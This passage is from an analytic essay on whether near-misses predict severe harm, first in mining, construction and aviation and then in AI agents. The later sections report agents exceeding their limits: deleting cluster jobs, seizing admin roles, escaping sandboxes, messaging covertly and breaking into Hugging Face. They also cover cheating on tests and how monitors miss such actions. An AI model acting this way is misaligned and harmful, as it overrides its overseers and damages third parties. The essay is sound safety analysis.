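| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | not significant |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01, not significant | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01, not significant | 1.04 |
| Near-miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The figures without controls mostly reflect the size of the mine. A mine with 500 workers will have more near-misses than a mine with five, and more deaths, even if both are equally safe per hour worked. When Yorio and Moore controlled for hours and for the other kinds of event, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths. Near-misses still did, but each additional one went with only 2% higher odds of a death. Twice the hours worked went with about 70% higher odds, roughly the same increase as for 27 additional near-misses.

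The two studies disagree about which injuries matter. Yorio and colleagues point to the different years and mines, but the methods also differ. The later study tested each kind of event separately, while the earlier one put all four into the same model. Mines with many lost-day injuries also tend to have many other reportable injuries, so their effects are hard to separate in a model that includes both. The studies also share seven years of data, so the second is only partly an independent check on the first. *Heinrich Revisited* presents the 2000–2012 results again for a mining audience, so it is not a third check.

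It also breaks the events down by cause. Roof falls made up 73% of the near-misses but only 9% of the deaths, while vehicles, conveyors and other powered haulage accounted for 0.4% of the near-misses and 29% of the deaths. The association therefore can't be mainly due to the same kinds of accident ending as near-misses one year and deaths the next.

The type of mine is a more likely explanation. Nearly half of the mines in both studies produce sand and gravel, mostly from open pits, which have no roof to fall. A mine that reports roof falls is probably underground, where work is generally more dangerous. Neither study controlled for mine type, so the number of near-misses may partly reflect whether a mine is underground.

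The models also mix differences between mines with changes at a single mine. If some mines always have many near-misses and a high risk of death, the models will find an association even if near-misses never rise before a death. NIOSH describes the association as one within individual mines, but the analysis does not establish that.

Yorio and colleagues also tested the reverse prediction. Mines that had a death in one year reported 67% more near-misses the next year than other mines with similar hours, but not significantly more injuries. They think a death makes people more willing to report near-misses, though the type of mine could also explain this result. Both studies warn that mines may under-report lesser events. The later study also says that a predictive relationship does not show causation, which weakens Yorio and Moore's expectation that reducing these events will reduce deaths.

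Even the relative importance of the events is uncertain. Yorio and Moore say that about 83 near-misses have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury. *Heinrich Revisited* repeats this figure, which seems to come from dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply rather than add, so the figures without controls imply about 25 near-misses, and those with controls about 16.

### What the association is worth at one mine

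These effects are too small to help the manager of a single mine much. If the chance of a fatal year is one in 300, ten more near-misses raise it to about one in 250. Few mines ever have ten more than usual, since the average mine had about one near-miss every eight years.

The best predictor in the 2000–2012 data was the total number of working days a mine lost to injuries. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year as mines that lost none and worked similar hours. Yorio and Moore chose the 100-day cut-off after trying several, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

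A regulator could still use a difference of this size, because it oversees many mines. At a base rate of one in 300, about three of 1,000 mines that lost no days would have a death in a given year, compared with about nine of 1,000 similar mines that lost more than 100 days. It would make sense to inspect the second group first, even though about 991 of those mines would have no deaths.

### Injury rates and deaths in construction

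Many American companies judge their safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested the measure on monthly records from ten companies in construction and related industries. The records covered 15 years according to the report's text and 17 according to its summary.

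"The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance" found no association between the recordable injury rate and deaths. It also estimated that the rate is 96–98% random, and that a company's past rate predicts its future rate reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data.

The report gives the total as 3.26 trillion hours, which can't be right, because it would require about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies for 15 years. My guess is that the true figure is 3.26 billion, which would mean a plausible average of about 11,000 workers per company.

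Much of the randomness comes from small numbers of injuries. A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but its underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year, to state a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05. The report therefore advises clients not to choose contractors by this rate. In one of its examples, chance could easily explain the difference between a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and one with 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8.

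Hallowell and colleagues also conclude that recordable injuries and deaths happen for different reasons. Their own finding about randomness weakens this conclusion, because injuries and deaths could have exactly the same causes and still look unrelated in these data. If only 2–4% of the variation in the injury rate reflects real differences in danger, the rate can't have a correlation of more than about 0.2 even with a perfect measure of danger (0 means unrelated, and 1 means moving in step). Monthly deaths are a very imperfect measure, since most months have none, so their correlation with the injury rate should be even lower.

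The report doesn't state how many deaths there were or how strong an association the data could rule out. An effect as small as the one in mines could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Airline accidents and passenger deaths

Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), by Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, compares major American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. Barnett and Wang measured the risk of death as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. This measure weights each crash by the share of passengers who died, so a crash that kills everyone on a half-empty plane counts as much as one that kills everyone on a full plane.

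The correlation between an airline's death risk and its rate of nonfatal events was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Airlines with more nonfatal events therefore tended to have slightly lower death risks, and this pattern was strongest for the events that seem most alarming.

These correlations are weak evidence of a real pattern. Even with a dozen airlines, a correlation of at least 0.34 in either direction would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Fatal accidents were also too rare to show which airlines were dangerous. The large national airlines had only 15 in 44.7 million flights from 1987 to 1996. USAir passengers faced about five times the risk of passengers on the others, but if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been a one-in-nine chance that some airline would have such a large share of the losses.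 In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

Barnett and Wang are right that a passenger couldn't use incident rates to choose a safer airline. But if the differences in death risk between airlines are mostly due to chance, no measure will predict them well, not even an incident count that reflects real danger.

The trend over time is harder to dismiss. Barnett (2007) notes in *Measure for Measure* that accidents on American domestic jets more than doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while accidents that killed more than half of the passengers fell by a factor of eight. Anyone who judged the risk of death by total accidents would have thought flying was becoming more dangerous.

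Barnett also explains why a nonfatal accident can be a good sign. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and the pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba with no deaths. The landing damaged the plane, so the event counts as an accident, but many people found it reassuring.

Skill of this kind can produce a negative correlation. If two airlines each have ten emergencies, and crews prevent deaths in nine of them at the first airline and six at the second, the first has fewer fatal accidents (one versus four) but more nonfatal ones (nine versus six). In the identity for the severe rate, r is the same for both airlines and s differs. The effect matters only when s is large. If one emergency in 10,000 ends in death, better crews hardly change the number of nonfatal accidents.

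### Why the results differ

The studies differ first in how they handle exposure, meaning the amount of work or flying. In the mines, much of the association between lesser and severe events disappeared once the researchers controlled for hours worked. The construction and airline studies used rates per hour or per flight from the start, so they had already removed the association that arises simply because more work or flying produces more events of both kinds.

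They also counted different things. A near-miss in the mining data is an event the law treats as dangerous, such as an explosion or a roof fall. The recordable injury rate includes a cut that needs four stitches but leaves out a falling load that narrowly misses someone. If the only lesser events that predict severe ones are those that come close to disaster, the mining near-misses should predict better than the injury rate.

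Medication errors show how much the choice of events can matter. Yorio and Moore report that Taxis, Gallivan and colleagues studied whether Heinrich's ratio could predict harm from such errors and found no evidence of a fixed ratio. This is unsurprising, since ten times the intended dose is harmless for some medicines and deadly for others, so a ward's ratio of errors to harm will depend on what it prescribes. But among wards that prescribe similar medicines, those that make more errors might still harm more patients.

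Differences in reporting can hide an association or reverse it. If one site has 100 near-misses and reports 80% of them, while a more dangerous site has 150 and reports 40%, the records will show 80 near-misses at the safer site and 60 at the more dangerous one. Yorio and colleagues cite research by Mendeloff and Burns in which American states with higher death rates tended to have lower rates of nonfatal injury. Poor reporting of minor injuries could explain this.

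The number of severe events also affects whether an association can be detected. Researchers could detect an effect of 2% per near-miss in the mines because the data included hundreds of fatal years. They could not have detected an effect that small with only 15 fatal airline accidents. So lesser events may well be weakly associated with severe ones in all these industries, with the association appearing only when the data include many severe events and people report the lesser ones consistently.

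### Severity grades for Claude Code sessions

Some of the most relevant figures for AI agents come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity scale ran from 0 for a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company.

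Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, where a second model checks risky actions, the figure was 2.4%. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This gives some support to using lesser events to rank systems, since the same mode was safer for both minor and serious harm. But it is only one comparison, and two unrelated measures would rank two modes the same way half the time. It also mainly compares two ways of checking an agent's actions, so it can't show whether an agent more inclined to overreach does more severe damage.

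The agreement between levels may also result partly from how sessions are counted. The figures for severity 7 include all more severe sessions, and the figures for lower levels may do the same. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode contain only minor unrequested harm. Adding the production-level cases gives 163 sessions with some unrequested harm in manual mode and 124 in auto mode. The totals at the lowest level then differ, even though sessions with only minor harm are equally common in both modes.

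Grading errors could have a similar effect. If the grading model wrongly gives one in ten minor cases a 7, a mode with 200 minor cases will have 20 false severe ones, and a mode with 50 will have five. The severe count will then rise with the minor count even if the two have no real connection. A second grader would help only if it made different mistakes. It would be better to check whether production data had disappeared.

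Another problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, rates of 6.3% and 2.4% would mean 63 production-level cases per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Auto-mode sessions could be flagged more often if the systems flag sessions in which auto mode blocks something, even though the block prevented any harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

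It also doesn't report how many sessions were graded. With 100 sessions in each mode, the difference would be about six cases to two, which could easily be chance. A difference of 126 to 48, as there would be with 2,000 sessions in each, is unlikely to be chance. But even a large sample wouldn't make the two groups comparable, since people who chose auto mode may have used it for different work.

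### Why public catalogues cannot supply a ratio

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a public list of 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of those involved harm to a real party. That is about one harmful event for every three harmless ones, compared with one major injury for every 300 no-injury accidents in Heinrich's accident triangle.

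The ratio mostly reflects how the events became public. Of the 336 records, 242 come from researchers who demonstrated an attack or disclosed a vulnerability, and only three of those involved real harm. The other 94 are attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 78 of them involved real harm. Among the failures without an attacker, which most resemble the Replit deletion, 34 of 38 were harmful. That share is surely so high because people seldom publish a failure that hurt nobody, not because agents cause harm more than eight times as often as they narrowly avoid it.

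The share of harmful records also depends on a few prolific sources. It rises from 24% to 31% without the largest source, and to 40% without the ten largest. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates. The registry's definition of harm is also much broader than severe harm, so even a complete registry would need a separate count of severe actions.

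A smaller catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has the same problem for a different reason. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It grades them by how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it tried to hide this. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

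But METR picked 18 of the incidents from more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests because they seemed the most interesting. If none of the other cases was as deceptive as those five, including them would cut the share from 11% to 4% or less. Another 21 incidents come from Anthropic's reports on its models, 13 of them from the report on Mythos Preview. These counts depend on how much Anthropic published as well as on how its models behaved. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

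### A comparison across model versions

A developer could test the association directly by comparing many versions of its agent. The developer would assign incoming sessions to versions at random and give every version the same permissions. Otherwise, users might give the better versions more dangerous work, and those versions would have more chances to take a severe action. Software would log every lesser event by type, whether or not anything flagged the session. A separate check of the affected systems would identify the severe actions.

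Two versions would not be enough to show a relationship, because unrelated counts often move in the same direction. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 with six versions, or about 0.44 with 20, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The number of sessions would be a bigger obstacle. If one session in 100,000 involves a severe action, a million sessions with one version would produce about ten severe actions. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from half to almost twice the observed one. Twenty versions would need 20 million sessions. These would probably have to come from real use, and the developer would have to keep riskier versions in service. Fewer sessions could be enough if the versions differed greatly, as Anthropic's models did on its test of destructive actions.

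The same data could also test whether lesser events predict how often severe ones occur. The developer would calculate the ratio of severe to lesser events from the first 15 versions and use it to predict the number of severe actions by the last five. If the ranking held but the predictions were badly wrong, the developer could use lesser events to choose the safer of two versions but not to estimate how often either would do severe damage.

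## What a blocked or aborted attempt says about an unguarded agent

Blocked attempts are probably the easiest lesser events to count, because the software that refuses a command can also log it. But a developer who compares two agents by their blocked attempts may choose the more dangerous one. Suppose model A attempts a destructive action 100 times in a million sessions, and its permissions stop 99% of the attempts. Model B makes 20 attempts in the same number of sessions, and its permissions stop 90%. The logs contain 99 blocked attempts for A and 18 for B, but A does severe damage once and B twice.

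### Attempt rate and yield

The blocked count mixes two quantities. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates them. The attempt rate is the probability that an agent tries to go beyond the limits its operator set, and the yield is the probability that the environment lets such an attempt take effect. Both apply to a single step of a run, given everything that has happened in the run so far. Their product is the probability of an out-of-scope effect at that step:

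effect rate = attempt rate × yield

A count of blocked attempts measures the attempt rate times one minus the yield, so it barely changes when strong barriers weaken. If the yield of A's attempts rose from 1% to 2%, its severe actions would double, but the number of blocked attempts would fall only from 99 to 98.

In the identity for the severe rate, r is the rate of attempts of a given type, and s is their conditional severity. This severity combines the yield with the chance that an action does severe harm once it takes effect. The example sets that chance at 100%, but it is far lower for most blocked actions.

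The formula is exact, but Bouke warns that it doesn't cleanly separate the agent's contribution from the environment's. An agent chooses its next attempt based on the tools it has and the blocks it has already hit, so the environment affects the attempt rate. The agent's choices also affect the yield, since a filter may stop some kinds of attempt more reliably than others. B's higher yield could mean that B works under looser permissions, or that it makes fewer but better-chosen attempts.

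A developer needs to know which explanation is right. If B's permissions are weaker, moving A to the same permissions would produce about ten severe actions per million sessions against B's two, so B is the safer model. If both models have the same permissions, A is safer while those permissions stay in place. Without any permission limits, A would do severe damage 100 times and B 20 times, provided that removing the limits didn't change what either model tried. Ranking the two models by blocked attempts therefore gives the wrong order for their current deployments but the right order for unguarded ones.

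The number of blocked attempts also depends on who or what does the blocking. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and the researchers replaced one permission request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Judged by blocked commands alone, the agent would look more than six times as reckless under auto mode, although the commands were identical. The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, so an agent judged by their refusals would seem to grow more careful over a long session.

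Planting commands lets researchers measure the yield without waiting for an accident. In this study it was about 11% for auto mode and 86% for people. Estimating the yield from an agent's own record is much harder. One success in A's 100 attempts is compatible with a true yield of anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and narrowing that range would mean waiting for additional severe actions, which counting lesser events was supposed to avoid. The weakness of planted commands is that an agent's own attempts may be harder to recognise.

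### Blocks during ordinary work

Many blocked attempts are not near-misses. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks under security rules like those companies commonly impose. The strictest set limited internet access to approved sites, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Under these rules, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records included at least one blocked action.

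Nobody had told the agents about the rules. They learned of a limit only when an ordinary error message appeared, so a first block can't show that an agent was willing to defy a rule. In one statistics task, for example, 31 of the 36 trials included a refused request to the main sites that distribute a standard software package, a request that a human programmer would probably have made too.

How often agents were blocked depended heavily on the task. Agents were blocked in 14.4% of trials when the benchmark's own solution still worked under the rules, 51.6% when the task needed a different solution, and 67.8% when the rules made the task impossible. Moving an agent from one kind of task to another could therefore more than triple its rate of blocks without any change in the agent.

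A total of all refusals is even less informative, because it depends heavily on retries. Refused internet requests made up 90.5% of the blocked actions that Davidovich and colleagues counted. Trials that ran into the internet limit averaged 10.5 such refusals, compared with 1.4 for trials that ran into the limit on administrator rights. Five tasks produced half of all the blocks. When the agents worked without restrictions, they had no blocked actions, because nothing could block them. The total for an unguarded agent is therefore zero however it behaves, and the same is true of an agent whose user has switched off the permission prompts.

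### What auto mode catches

Auto mode's blocks ought to be more informative, since Anthropic designed it to stop dangerous actions and let everything else through. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check. Other actions go to a fast filter told to block when in doubt, and a slower check then reasons about the actions the filter flags. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action.

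Anthropic reports that the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, those that go beyond what the user would approve. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, the rates mentioned earlier. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

At those rates, most blocks are false alarms even if one action in 1,000 is overeager, and nobody outside the company knows the true share of overeager actions. If it is one in 10,000, a million actions produce 83 correct blocks and about 4,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of blocks are correct. If new training doubled the number of overeager actions, total blocks would rise by just 2%, which a developer could easily overlook.

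The payroll company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its auto mode sessions, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the checks are effective. They may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 ordinary actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

The overeager actions that auto mode blocks also differ from those it misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, if a user asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the checking model might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A log of blocks will therefore over-represent plainly unauthorised actions relative to those the user's request could seem to permit.

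The log also understates how persistent an unguarded agent would be. After each block, the agent is told the reason and instructed to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in a person or ends the run, so an agent that would have tried 50 times in a row leaves the same three blocks in the log as one that was about to give up.

Some of the blocks do look like real near-misses. Anthropic describes three serious actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

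- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its software) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
- When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

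These attempts are much better evidence about an unguarded agent than a refused download, because Claude had already issued the commands and they would presumably have run without a barrier. The potential harm varies, though. The mass deletion would have done damage immediately, whereas the harm from publishing the report depended on its contents and who saw it, and excessive access does harm only if someone later misuses it or makes a mistake with it.

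The three cases don't show how often blocked actions are serious. Anthropic graded its flagged sessions for severity but not these blocks, and it didn't report how many blocks it looked through to find the three. Three serious cases would be alarming among 100 blocks but might not be among a million.

### The same model with and without a barrier

Researchers can test what a blocked attempt implies by running the same model with and without the barrier. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) did this with two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The models handled bank transfers in a simulation whose rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger ones. One version blocked violations, and another let them go through.

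On prompts that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs when the simulation blocked it, and completed one in 41% of runs when the simulation allowed it. Enforcement can't be why the second figure is lower, because that figure comes from the version without enforcement. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions. Bouke mistakenly treats both figures as results from the same runs, which would imply a yield of 50%. In a study by Ivanov that Bouke also cites, attempts and completions were counted in the same runs. One model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and completed it in three, a yield of 13%.

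If the percentages for Llama are right, blocked attempts overstated the unguarded model's violations by a factor of two. However, the sample sizes are inconsistent. Yu and colleagues describe 1,500 runs, 50 for each combination of model, prompt type and simulation version, but give a sample of 100 for this comparison. A rate of 41% is impossible with 50 runs, since 20 violations would be 40% and 21 would be 42%.

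The numbers would be consistent if Llama broke the rules in 41 of the 50 blocked runs and 41 of the 50 permitted ones, though this is a guess. It would then have broken the rules in 82 of 100 runs and completed the violation in 41. Both published percentages would be correct as shares of all 100 runs, but the model would have broken the rules equally often with and without the barrier. That would fit the design, because the researchers had turned off random variation in the model's answers and used the same prompts in both versions of the experiment.

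A blocked attempt can also differ from what the model does when unguarded. In their example, the task was to move $2,000. The model tried a single $2,000 transfer in the blocked version and made two $1,000 transfers in the permissive version. Both break the rules, but a log of transfers over the limit would include only the $2,000 transfer. In this case, the blocked attempt was a good sign that the unguarded model would break the rules, but it didn't show how.

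Yu and colleagues also claim that their method reveals the model's intent, and they label the blocked transfer "Intent only". A log shows what a model tried to do but not why. A model that gets the arithmetic wrong can exceed a limit without meaning to. In runs without tools, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice up to 18% of the time, and the researchers suspect that it had misread the rules (although their abstract states that both models complied perfectly in that setting). Repeating the prompts with the arithmetic already done would help distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations.

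### No violations but more questions

Newer models can behave very differently. In *Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, 840 times on 14 simulated office jobs such as handling refunds and coding invoices. Each job set a target of 100%, but honest work could reach only 80–90%. The model had a tool that the rules reserved for someone else. Using that tool would have closed the gap in two-thirds of the runs and had no effect in the rest.

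Neither version ever called the prohibited tool. Xu and Wu had no barrier in place and found no calls to it of any kind, so the agents made no attempts. This contradicts Bouke's suggestion that the software blocked the tool, which would have made the yield zero and left the attempt rate unknown. If all 840 runs count as one sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.36% on the attempt rate. That is reassuring about office work under an explicit rule, but far too high to rule out the rates that matter for severe actions.

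Xu and Wu also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At maximum effort, the models more often looked up how the target was calculated, which the rules allowed. The share of Terra's runs with such a lookup rose from 39.3% to 78.6% where the prohibited tool had no effect, and from 47.6% to 72.6% where the tool worked but only a lookup would reveal that. Xu and Wu had expected a larger rise where the information could help the model cheat, but they didn't find one.

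A developer who treated these queries as precursors would have seen them double in some of the jobs while violations stayed at zero. The queries could also reflect caution, since a careful employee checks the rules too. Xu and Wu ran the low-effort trials of each job before the high-effort ones, so a change in OpenAI's service over those few days could explain part of the increase. Bouke nevertheless treats the queries as the same kind of signal as blocked attempts, although the model was allowed to make them and nothing blocked them.

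Effort may matter more in other settings. Bouke read a chart in OpenAI's report on the break-in at Hugging Face and found that the share of agents using an unauthorised message board rose from about zero at the lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest. Many of the tasks in that test had never been solved by any model. Xu and Wu's jobs also contained items the model couldn't complete, but the rules allowed it to set those aside.

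### When the agent stops by itself

Giving models a legitimate alternative to cheating can greatly reduce how often they cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a task for a human, which ended the run. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The original prompt had already told the models to stop and explain if a test was flawed, so the improvement came from giving them a definite way to do so.

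A model may flag a task before it has considered cheating, so a flag isn't necessarily an aborted attempt. Zhong and colleagues report how often models cheated but not how often they flagged a task. The option to flag may have made GPT-5 less inclined to cheat, or it may have ended runs before the model tried to. Either way, GPT-5 cheated six times as often in one setting as in the other, so its attempt rate depended on the setting and a developer could not rely on a single measurement.

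In Bouke's model, the risk of an out-of-scope effect during an impossible task depends heavily on how readily the agent gives up. If the agent has a 1% chance of causing such an effect and a 1% chance of giving up at each step, and nothing else ends the run, half of all runs will eventually end in an out-of-scope effect. If the chance of giving up rises to 9%, only a tenth will, even though the chance of an out-of-scope effect at each step is unchanged. Coding agents don't seem to give up readily. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, the strictest rules raised the share of runs that ended early only from 2.4% to 2.7% among tasks that were still possible.

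Aborted steps have one advantage over blocked attempts as evidence about an unguarded agent, since the restraint comes from the agent and might remain without the barriers. But a single abort shows only that the agent can stop, not how reliably it does.

In one incident that Anthropic found among its cybersecurity tests, an internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped as soon as it identified the systems as real. When researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been lucky. Anyone who had only the original log would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

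According to Bouke, Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions during similar tests once it recognised that the targets were real. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an account by the company that built the tests, doesn't name Gemini or mention that any model stopped. Three stops out of three are encouraging, but an agent that stopped only 40% of the time would still stop in all three about 6% of the time. Gemini also stopped only after the intrusions had begun, which may have limited the harm but did not prevent unauthorised access. Irregular reports such incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a developer would need a great many runs to learn how reliably a model stops.

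Bouke quotes Anthropic's finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the model "attempted to give up seven more times". Anthropic reports that the model broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort. A log that recorded only how runs ended would omit these attempts to stop. Bouke therefore distinguishes the probability that an agent tries to stop from the probability that a stop takes effect, much as one distinguishes attempt rate from yield. It is unclear how much restraint the eight attempts show, because the model could presumably have done nothing instead of attacking.

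### What the logs leave out

Most published tests don't record enough to make these distinctions. Bouke audited 102 agent evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that only 11 fully separated blocked attempts from those that took effect. Another 12 did so partly, and the other 79 either didn't or didn't say whether they did. The figure of 11 is approximate, because two readers who independently assessed a sample of the evaluations agreed only about three-quarters of the time on such questions. Only 26 evaluations counted a safe stop as a separate outcome.

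Incident reports have a similar gap. Bouke examined 22 of them, 20 of which described an action that took effect outside the agent's limits. The reports omit how many attempts came before the successful one and how many of those a barrier stopped, so they can't be used to calculate the attempt rate or the yield.

Bouke proposes that developers keep one record for each attempt. The main entries would help with the problems described above.

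| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Whether the attempt took effect | The yield, separately from the attempt rate |
| The attempt's place in the run, and the limit on attempts | Whether many blocks came from one persistent agent |
| Whether the agent could complete the task within its limits | Whether an impossible task may have prompted the attempt |
| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether that worked | Aborted steps, including failed ones |
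| Whether a monitor ended the run | Whether the agent might have made further attempts |
| What followed an out-of-scope effect | Whether the agent withdrew by itself |

This list leaves out severity, so a refused download and a refused deletion of training jobs would both go into the log only as blocked attempts. Developers would also need to record what the action would have affected, whether the agent knew of the rule, whether the user had approved the action, and which version of the barrier stopped it. With those details they could pick out the few blocks that might have been near-misses.

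They could then run each of those commands in a sandboxed copy of the system to see what damage it would have done. They could also restart the agent from the step before the block, with the barrier removed, to learn whether it issues the same command again, finds another way to do the same harm, or gives up. As with Anthropic's research model, one restart would not be enough. If the agent did the damage in 30 of 100 restarts, the true probability from that starting point would probably be between about 21% and 40%.

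## Whether lesser events give usable warning in advance

A lesser event that predicts a severe one is useless as a warning if people recognise it too late to act. The fullest record for judging this comes from OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company later published a dated account of what its agents had done over the previous two months and which staff had noticed.

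### The two months before the break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes with little or no access to the internet. To install software, they used a shared internal package store called Artifactory. Some were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for such tests in order to measure what a model can do. OpenAI gives this sequence:

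| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet through the store and failed | OpenAI mentions nobody |
| 12–13 May | Left a note asking for a missing file; others found such notes and began exchanging messages | OpenAI mentions nobody |
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with the help of the notes | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
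| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during a hacking test | A security alert led responders to the test and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the store down and made repairs |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, within a day or so of the tests resuming, and set up a new message board | OpenAI mentions nobody |
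| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and, a day later, to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The sequence began with an ordinary task on 8 May, when OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it had no way to open. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI had not meant to set tasks that the agents couldn't finish.

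OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the break-in, but what they knew didn't reach everyone who needed it. The responders on 27 June worked out that agents were using the store as a message board, and a team had seen the same kind of activity in late May. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance. On 17 July, after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

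In July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to gain control, and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. These repairs addressed how the agents had got in, but not why they were trying. On 6 July, about 12 hours after the rebuilt store came online, it refused three requests for outside addresses. If agents made those requests, as seems likely, the repairs had made attempts less likely to succeed without making them less frequent. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

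There was enough time to act on the early events. The break-in began 64 days after the first failed attempt and 14 days after the June alert. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, so the response was slow compared with the agents. But if responders had acted as quickly on the June alert, they could have ended the June run almost two weeks before the break-in.

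### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the break-in, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more and more often as training went on, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site's interface didn't allow. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward.

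By contrast, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat during the same kind of training, but the rate of its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer who counted all unauthorised messages equally would have missed this rise. This supports the view that lesser events predict severe ones only when weighted by severity.

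The support is limited because OpenAI made these measurements after it knew what to look for, and it says that hindsight had improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. It also published the trends without comparable figures for models that never broke into anything. If serious messages rose just as sharply while those models trained, the rise is a poor predictor of break-ins.

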